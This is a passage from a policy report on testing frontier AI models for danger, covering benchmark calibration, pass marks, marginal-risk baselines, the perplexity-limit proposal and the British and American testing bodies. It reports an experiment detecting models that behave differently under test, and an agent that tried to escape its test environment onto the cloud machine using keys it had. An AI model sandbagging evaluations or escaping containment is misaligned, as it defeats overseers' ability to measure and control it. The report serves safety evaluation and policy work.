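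Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, applied the idea to safety in August 2026. They gave 192 models eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. They estimated item difficulty from the results of three-quarters of the models and tried shortened tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97–99% less to run than the full benchmark.

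Adaptive selection's advantage shrank as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For questions that are quick to run, a regulator could draw 50 at random instead of selecting them adaptively. Adaptive selection should help more when each item is a long simulated attack, but neither study tested it on such tasks.

The same mathematics can help detect a model that behaves differently under test. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious in tests, sometimes only on certain items. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models, the check caught at least 80% of cases where the model was cautious only on certain items. It caught only 35% of cases where the model was cautious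 throughout, because the answers then resembled those of a genuinely cautious model. Comparing results with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of those cases. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour, instead of following a simple instruction, might be harder to detect.

### Joining tests that different models took

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one scale. No model has been tested on every benchmark, but Murphy notes that the index allows comparison even between models tested on different tasks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as item response theory does for a test question, and gives each model one ability. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the known scores.

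The links come from models that took more than one test. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 73% on test X and 50% on test Y. Test Y is therefore one unit harder than X. Model B scores 73% on Y and 50% on a third test, Z, so B is one unit more able than A, and Z is one unit harder than Y. Model A never took Z, but its expected score on Z is 27%.

In this example, everything depends on Y. If B had seen the answers to Y in training, both B's ability and Z's difficulty would come out too high. A real index has many more links, which reduce the effect of such errors. It still reduces each model to one number, which hides uneven abilities like Kimi K3's in coding and hacking. The index can help decide which models to examine more closely, but not whether a model is dangerous.

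Recalculating everything after adding a benchmark also changes the old scores. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, avoid this by fixing the difficulty of the anchor items and fitting only the new items around them. With 100 anchors from each dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2–3 percentage points. Anchors from across the range of difficulty worked much better than the items with the highest discrimination. The method needed results from roughly 100 models to be reliable on one of the two suites they studied, but 25 were enough on the other. They added existing datasets in random order, so the experiment did not reproduce a safety tester's situation, in which each new set is harder and each generation of models is stronger.

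When a model is too strong for the anchors, a tester needs new items near the model's level. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system that generates such items on demand and places them on the scale that the anchors define.

### The cyber tests of 2026

Older cyber benchmarks set isolated tasks, such as a staged hacking puzzle or a software flaw that someone had already fixed. By late 2025, the security-testing company Armadin considered the public ones useless. Its co-founder David Slater said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that Armadin's AI agents had passed all of them within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Armadin sells its own testing, which gives Slater a reason to criticize the free alternatives, but the perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that he was right about how quickly AI outgrows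 these tests.

In late June 2026 Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a benchmark of offensive operations. It tests whether a model can run its own code on someone else's machine, gain higher permissions and reach a restricted network, which are all parts of a real intrusion. The companies Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar tests. Anthropic began work with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark that measures whether a jailbreak is possible and how much harm it can lead to. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

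Splitting an attack into stages keeps a test useful for longer, because two models that both fail to finish The Last Ones can still get different scores. Testers can also make such a network harder by adding defences. Slater also wants tests to record how much effort or money an attack takes, which would still distinguish between models once all of them succeed.

But realistic tests are expensive to build and increasingly hard to contain. Slater described an agent that tried to escape its test environment onto the underlying cloud machine, using keys it had access to. Such tests also tend to have few items. UK AISI and CAISI could place Kimi K3 only roughly on their combined cyber scale because they had to rely on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Even if all 41 were perfectly matched to the model, one pass-or-fail attempt at each would give a standard error of 0.31 units.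 On the points scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 95% range would be at least 111 points either way. DeepSeek V4 Pro's range, from nine benchmarks, was 28 points either way.

### Keeping the meaning of a renewed test

Ulurmak and Kurban propose combining stable anchors, regularly refreshed items that developers can't see, dated releases, and periodic checks against human judgement or real tasks. Hidden items limit contamination, anchors preserve the scale, and dates show which version a score belongs to. The periodic checks are meant to catch a test that gives consistent scores but no longer measures the danger. Ulurmak and Kurban have not tested the combination, and they acknowledge a conflict within it. Keeping items private prevents leaks and keeps the items useful for longer, but it makes the test harder for outsiders to audit.

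Anchors need particular care because they are the oldest items and so the most likely to have leaked. Suppose the models that a tester uses for calibration have an ability of 2 but score 95% on leaked anchors, instead of the 88% they would score without the leak. The formula then gives them an ability of about 3. If they score 50% on the new items, it gives those items a difficulty of about 3 as well, and every later model tested on them looks about one unit more able than it is. Anchors also become too easy, so the tester has to replace them with newer items, and each replacement adds some error.

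A more serious objection is that whoever renews a test can change what it measures without anyone noticing, perhaps even themselves, because "safety" is such a broad label. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7 between the two kinds of benchmark. A tester who replaced some of the harmful requests with harmless ones would therefore lower the most cautious models in the ranking, even if the test kept the same name. Deniz and colleagues found an example of mixed measures in an existing safety leaderboard, which averaged seven tests of refusal with two tests of whether a model's output contained harmful language. The combined ranking was unrelated to the ranking on their new refusal test, but the ranking from the seven refusal tests alone agreed with it fairly well.

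Anchors protect against this only in part. The simple formula assumes that all the items measure one ability, so a change of subject can look like a change in difficulty. One warning sign is that models with equal scores on the anchors do very differently on particular new items. But this check also depends on sound anchors. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide items that have shifted and make sound ones look suspect. Whoever chooses the anchors therefore has a good deal of power over whether anyone detects a change.

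Secrecy makes such a change harder for outsiders to spot. In a July 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong warned that safety tests must become higher-stakes as models improve, which could shut academics out of the research. A regulator could at least publish the rules for generating test items, release retired items, and let a few outside experts read the current ones.

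It could also run the old and new versions on the same models and publish both sets of scores, but this takes more models than testers usually have. Costa calculates that a comparison with seven models, like the one between METR's two versions, can reliably detect only a change of about 25% in the scale, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 models. The models have to remain available for years, so Costa recommends a standing panel of open-weight models. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the panel could not check the top of the scale until some months after a regulator first needed it.

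## Setting the pass mark and revising it

With sound anchors, a regulator can put this year's models and last year's on one scale, but someone still has to decide where on that scale the danger begins. AI developers have made most of the attempts so far, in safety frameworks they write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI. Most of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as points where particular abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

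A threshold describes something a model could do in the world, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers use a test result, the pass mark, in its place. The pass mark can be wrong because the threshold is in the wrong place, or because the test is a poor guide to whether a model has crossed it.

### How a score becomes a decision

According to OpenAI's 2025 framework update, an internal advisory group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release. A model can therefore have dangerous abilities and still be released if its safeguards are strong enough. When a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the release decision depends almost entirely on the capability report.

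Testers use some pass marks to rule danger out, treating a model that scores below the mark as too weak to do the harm. They use others to show danger, treating a model that scores above the mark as able to do it. Testers usually set rule-out marks on easy tests, such as a virology quiz, so the typical error is a false alarm, though they can also miss a dangerous model if they elicit its abilities poorly. They set marks that show danger on hard, realistic tests, such as a complete attack on a simulated network. These tests give few false alarms but miss models that would have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. A model that scores above the rule-out mark but below the one that shows danger needs further study, such as a trial with human participants.

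Ruling danger out also takes far more evidence. Kimi K3's single complete attack in ten attempts was enough to show that it could break into the simulated network. Had it failed all ten times, the result would have shown much less. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

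p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A tester would need about 300 failures without a success to lower that bound to 1%. Even low success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. A model with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time.

Rule-out marks also stop working as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark from July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that once these marks stop working, developers would have to argue that a model cannot do dangerous things while people are watching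 it closely, rather than that it cannot do them at all.

An open-weight developer cannot argue that monitoring makes its model safe to release, because nobody monitors the downloaded copies. It has to show either that the model is too weak to be dangerous or that the release adds little to what people can already do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) relies less on scores than its predecessors did. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. This lets them use the best evidence available at the time, but Anthropic admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as good evidence. A regulator that adopted this approach would avoid enforcing an outdated score, but developers would find it harder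 to know in advance whether they will pass.

### An absolute level

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are examples of an absolute baseline. One concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Another concerns models that can replace scarce experts. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

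A tester can examine the first ability with an uplift study on novices. Suppose 10% of the control group and 30% of the group with the model complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The model adds 20 percentage points, and the regulator has to decide how large an increase is too large, because Anthropic doesn't define "significantly" numerically.

The result also depends on which tools the control group may use. If its members had last year's best AI model and 25% of them succeeded, the new model would add only five percentage points. Its abilities would be the same, but the trial would measure its advantage over last year's model. A regulator who wants an absolute pass mark therefore has to keep the control group's tools constant as well as the score.

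Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If ordinary progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Requiring automation to be a plausible cause prevents false alarms. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. That was nearly a doubling, but a new training method can explain it without any automation of research.

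### Standing relative to the frontier

A regulator can also compare a model with its strongest rivals. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk, its highest level, if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. When OpenAI wrote its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, it planned to keep using and developing the *Preparedness Framework*.

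A relative pass mark is easy to apply because it requires only ranking models, not estimating where danger begins. But if every leading model is dangerous, a model that matches them still passes. Open-weight models trail the best closed models, so they would nearly always pass, even with an ability that closed developers consider safe only behind filters and monitoring.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. OpenAI applies the idea when it chooses which dangers to track. The Decoder reported that these must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Anthropic uses it in its threshold for new biological weapons, which compares what a team could do with the model to what it could "otherwise" do. A footnote sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023,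 so models released since then do not raise it.

OpenAI used a moving baseline for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. It trained copies of the model for malicious tasks and concluded that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline "a moving target", set without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable evaluations.

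Small steps can take a moving baseline a long way. Suppose a rule lets each new open-weight model exceed the best existing one by 10% on some measure of danger, which starts at 100. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next:

| Release | Level | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
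| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 95% |

After seven releases, the level has risen by 95% (1.1⁷ = 1.95) and no model has failed. If the rule had instead allowed a total increase of 50% over a frozen baseline, the fifth model would have failed. The seven models can come from different companies. A developer that publishes no evaluation can therefore raise the baseline for everyone else, which gives the least careful developer the most influence on the standard.

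Noise can make the steps even larger. If an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 62, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. A developer could truthfully report finding no significant increase in danger. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the increase is below the limit, and accept that small tests often can't provide it.

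### The defence of the marginal baseline

The defence is that if criminals can already download a model that writes working attack code, withholding a second model with the same ability would not stop them, but it would deprive researchers and small companies of a model that may be cheaper, better documented or easier to study. An absolute mark that did not account for this would add a burden without improving safety, and the burden would fall hardest on developers who arrive later.

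Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's review concluded that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than commitments that a company will not keep. But Anthropic benefits commercially from a policy that lets it keep up with its rivals, and it wrote in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

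The defence is convincing when the existing model is a substitute for the new one. A closed model behind filters isn't a substitute for one that anyone can download and retrain, even if the two score the same. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with closed as well as open models was therefore too generous, unless attackers could have used the closed ones just as freely. Price and hardware also matter. If a new model can do a harmful task on a laptop and the old one needed a data centre, the release gives that ability to many more people.

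The defence also does not apply to the first model with a dangerous ability, because the ability is not already available until someone publishes that model. A regulator could apply an absolute mark to every release and let a developer that exceeds it argue that an equivalent model is already available to the same users. The new model would have to add nothing significant, with no 10% allowance. This would spare developers that release later without letting the permitted level gradually rise, but it would also reward whoever broke the rule first.

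A frozen baseline has its own weakness, because it becomes less useful over time for measuring what one release would change. A model that far exceeds the best of 2023 may add nothing to what is already available in 2026. The comparison is still useful for tracking the total change since the baseline was set.

### How much margin to leave

A model's measured ability on the day of release is usually lower than what people will eventually get out of it, because elicitation keeps improving. Testers also need months to write a new test when the old one fails. The pass mark therefore has to be lower than the level at which danger begins. A simple version of the calculation is

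pass mark = D − u − gT

where D is the level at which danger begins, u is the uncertainty of the measurement, g is the monthly gain from better elicitation, and T is the number of months before someone can respond to a newly discovered danger.

For a closed model, T might be six months: three to revise the test, and three to retest the model and repair its safeguards. For an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies. T lasts until better defences or newer models have made the old one unimportant, perhaps two years. Suppose that danger begins at 1,000 points on the scale CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that the measurement is uncertain by 28 points, and that better elicitation adds 10 points a month:

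| Release | T | Calculation | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 6 months | 1,000 − 28 − 60 | 912 |
| Open-weight | 24 months | 1,000 − 28 − 240 | 732 |

If the uncertainty were 111 points, as it could be with a test of only 41 tasks, the pass marks would fall to 829 and 649. So a more precise test would let a regulator approve stronger models without accepting more risk.

The limit for open-weight models is 180 points lower because their release cannot be reversed. CAISI's figures imply that the best closed models gained about 58 points a month. At that pace, an open-weight developer would reach its limit about three months before a closed one. But the elicitation gain of 10 points a month is an invented figure, and the true one may be much higher. If ARC-AGI-3 scores were ordinary success rates, the two changes of setup that helped GPT-5.6 Sol would amount to a gain of about 250 points.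 Elicitation gains probably slow down as users exhaust the easy improvements, and they differ between tasks, so a regulator would have to estimate them by retesting old models with current tools. Open-weight models also need an allowance for what further training can add, which requires separate tests.

Developers' frameworks include margins but often don't quantify them. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies protections before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels in some domains. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the tracked levels but criticises the framework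 for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### The proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that such limits are necessary to keep people in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

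Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = exp(loss)

For probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens, and better models have lower perplexity.

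Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), saying that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The measure's main attraction is that it tracks general progress, which may bring unexpected dangers, while a bioweapons test can detect only the danger its writers thought of. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

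Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Kaplan's figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. They also show that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little change between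 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

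Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

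The two companies' figures are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers the perplexity per token. If one model predicts a whole word with probability 1/16, its loss is 2.77. If another predicts the same word in two halves, each with probability 1/4, its loss per token is 1.39, even though it predicts the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

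Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance suddenly when it was loosened. They think even a temporary delay would probably be worthwhile.

For a regulator deciding on a particular release, however, Kaplan's evidence rules out perplexity as the only pass mark. Perplexity can't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o or show whether a model knows more about viruses than about poetry. Low perplexity would be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but the regulator would still need other evidence to clear a model with high perplexity.

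### Changing the mark

Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, at intervals of four to six weeks. Google DeepMind has revised its framework every seven to nine months. A company can change its own rules this quickly because it knows what it is about to release. Other developers need notice of a change in a legal pass mark, particularly if they have already paid for a training run that takes months. But during a long notice period, new models can pass under a mark the regulator already knows is wrong.

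A regulator can ease this conflict by giving different notice for different changes. The periods below are a matter of judgement:

| Trigger | Change | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models reach the test's maximum or can no longer be told apart | Add harder tasks and keep the same danger level | 90 days; until then, treat top scores as missing evidence |
| Better elicitation raises an already tested model by more than the margin allowed | Lower the mark | None for unreleased models |
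| An incident or human trial shows that the mark is too lax | Lower the mark | None for unreleased models |
| New evidence shows that the mark is too strict | Raise the mark | 90 days, with the evidence published |
| Open-weight models exceed the frozen baseline by a set total | Review the danger level and the marginal-risk exception | 90 days, unless the review finds an urgent danger |

Even without a trigger, the regulator should review the pass mark every six months, because a dangerous ability can pass from closed to open-weight models within a year. It should also record whether each change is due to new evidence about danger or to competitive pressure. OpenAI loosened its earlier commitments when it decided to consider releasing models above medium risk, as did Anthropic when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. There may be good reasons for such changes,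 but a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a rival releases its model.

The developer of a closed model already on sale would have to retest it against the new mark, perhaps within 30 days. If the model failed, the developer would add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it.

Recalling open weights would do little, so the regulator could apply the new mark to the next version and warn the people who have to defend against the current one. Software companies could fix the flaws the model is good at finding, and firms that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully. The regulator should not penalize a developer that passed the mark in force at the time and concealed nothing just because the mark later changed. Otherwise, every open-weight release would carry a risk that the developer could neither calculate nor end.

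## Choosing who sets the tests

Whoever picks the anchor items, writes the new tasks and moves the pass mark has a large say in which models reach the public. A national institute could do this work, or the developers themselves, a standards body, independent evaluators or civil society groups. The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that wants to sell it, while the people with the best claim to speak for the public rarely know how to attack a simulated network. The ratings below are a matter of judgement:

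| Candidate | Expertise | Access to models | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | High, if it can pay specialists | Whatever developers agree to, unless a law compels them | From companies, but not from ministers | Days to weeks | Answers to an elected government |
| Developers | Highest | Complete | None | Fastest | Weak |
| Standards body | Mixed | None of its own | Large firms can spare the most delegates | Years | Formal procedure, little public attention |
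| Independent evaluators | High, but in few organisations | By contract | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Weeks | Reputation only |
| Civil society | Strong on harms, thin on technical testing | None | Usually good | Slow | Broad, if the groups differ in outlook |

Standards bodies are the easiest candidates to rule out for setting the tests themselves. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write technical standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. A process that takes two years or more can't keep up when models saturate tests in months. Standards bodies could still settle things that change slowly, such as how to report a result or secure a test environment.

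Civil society groups can contribute most to choosing the danger level. Someone has to decide how many extra novices may succeed at a dangerous task before a model is too risky to release. That is a judgment about acceptable harm, on which cyber specialists have no special authority. Writing the tasks is different work, which leaves the institute, the developers and the independent evaluators as serious candidates for building and running the tests. Most of the recent evidence about them comes from Britain and the United States.

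### Britain's institute

The Lords committee wanted the institute to develop compulsory tests. In its reply of May 2024, the government left testing voluntary. Ministers said at the time that they would eventually legislate on the most powerful models, once they understood the risks better.

Later that month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Companies had reportedly promised this access at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused and publish the company's reasons. They had only suggestions as evidence because the arrangement was voluntary and nobody had to tell Parliament whether companies were complying.

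In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It kept its work on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and ministers said it would not concentrate on bias or free speech. It tests closed models by agreement and open-weight models by downloading them. Cooperation seems to have improved since 2024. For its July 2026 comparison with Kimi K3, the institute had the outer safeguards of US models switched off. It also works fast, and published its assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights came out.

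It still lacks a legal right to see a model. In July 2024 the Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes independent checks on AI, and that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. A parliamentary committee called for a British bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come first. A bill therefore looks unlikely until well into 2027.

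The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a test after release comes too late to change the copies people have already downloaded. Only a right to access models before release would help, and neither the institute nor the planned compact provides one.

### The American centre under three names

The United States began in much the same way. A 2023 executive order under President Biden established the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and the institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although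 he indicated that the centre would not abandon safety.

The testing continued. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the two older agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The centre had strong access and expertise, although it had no power to compel anyone.

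On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The centre therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's duties can conflict. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is supposed to evaluate risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, serve as industry's main point of contact in government, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An official who finds a dangerous ability in an American model may therefore give an argument to the foreign regulators the centre is supposed to resist. This conflict is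 a reason to have someone outside the centre check its results, though it does not show that anyone has softened a finding.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Nearly everyone with experience of testing frontier models has worked for a developer or been paid by one, so an institute will lack expertise unless it hires people whose loyalties will be suspected.

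### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave the main role in frontier testing to agencies outside the Commerce Department. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The Commerce Department is only among those they consult, and a May draft had left out even that role for the commerce secretary, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

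The order sets out a voluntary review that would run as follows:

1. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
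4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The developer then releases the model when it chooses. The order states that this section of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance. The order's 30-day period also ends when trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later.

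BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review and that some industry officials wanted 14. A shorter review favours automated tests over trials with people, because thirty days is enough for repeated runs of a simulated attack but not for an uplift study that takes months.

Because the scope threshold is classified, a developer can't tell from public information whether its model is covered and has to ask. Google and OpenAI can call people they already deal with. A small company without a security-cleared employee may not know whom to ask or be able to hear the full answer.

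The review is voluntary, but the government has stronger powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called this extension of export controls unprecedented. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may find it hard to decline a voluntary review. The directive applied only to one named company and was not based on a published pass mark.

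### What the unpublished framework contains

A White House official said the administration had finished the details of the voluntary review by the order's deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with a larger group of companies. The order had not classified the framework, but the official said that did not mean the government would "broadcast" the details "to everyone".

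Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on several people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and adds that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. A range of officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

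The exemption may not last, since the administration reportedly plans to add open models that reach frontier level. If it does add them, "state of the art" will need a definition. Kimi K3.1 Pro might qualify on a general index but not in hacking, which is the only ability the order's classified benchmarks measure.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This improves the test, because an early version may be weaker than the final one, but it leaves less time for repairs. If reviewers find a serious fault on day 25, the company has five days to fix it and a strong temptation to release the model anyway.

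Another problem is that no single office is in charge. If the NSA, the Treasury and the White House interpret the same test result differently, nobody outside government knows whose interpretation counts, and a developer can't appeal a decision without knowing who made it.

### The campaign to publish it

One of the summer's two disputes about secrecy concerned test results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which followed a Wall Street Journal story. On 30 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to the White House about the reported halt, and Khanna raised it with Lutnick in August. Publication did not stop altogether, since the joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model,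 appeared in July. But American readers could find government test results more easily for a downloadable foreign model than for the models most of them use.

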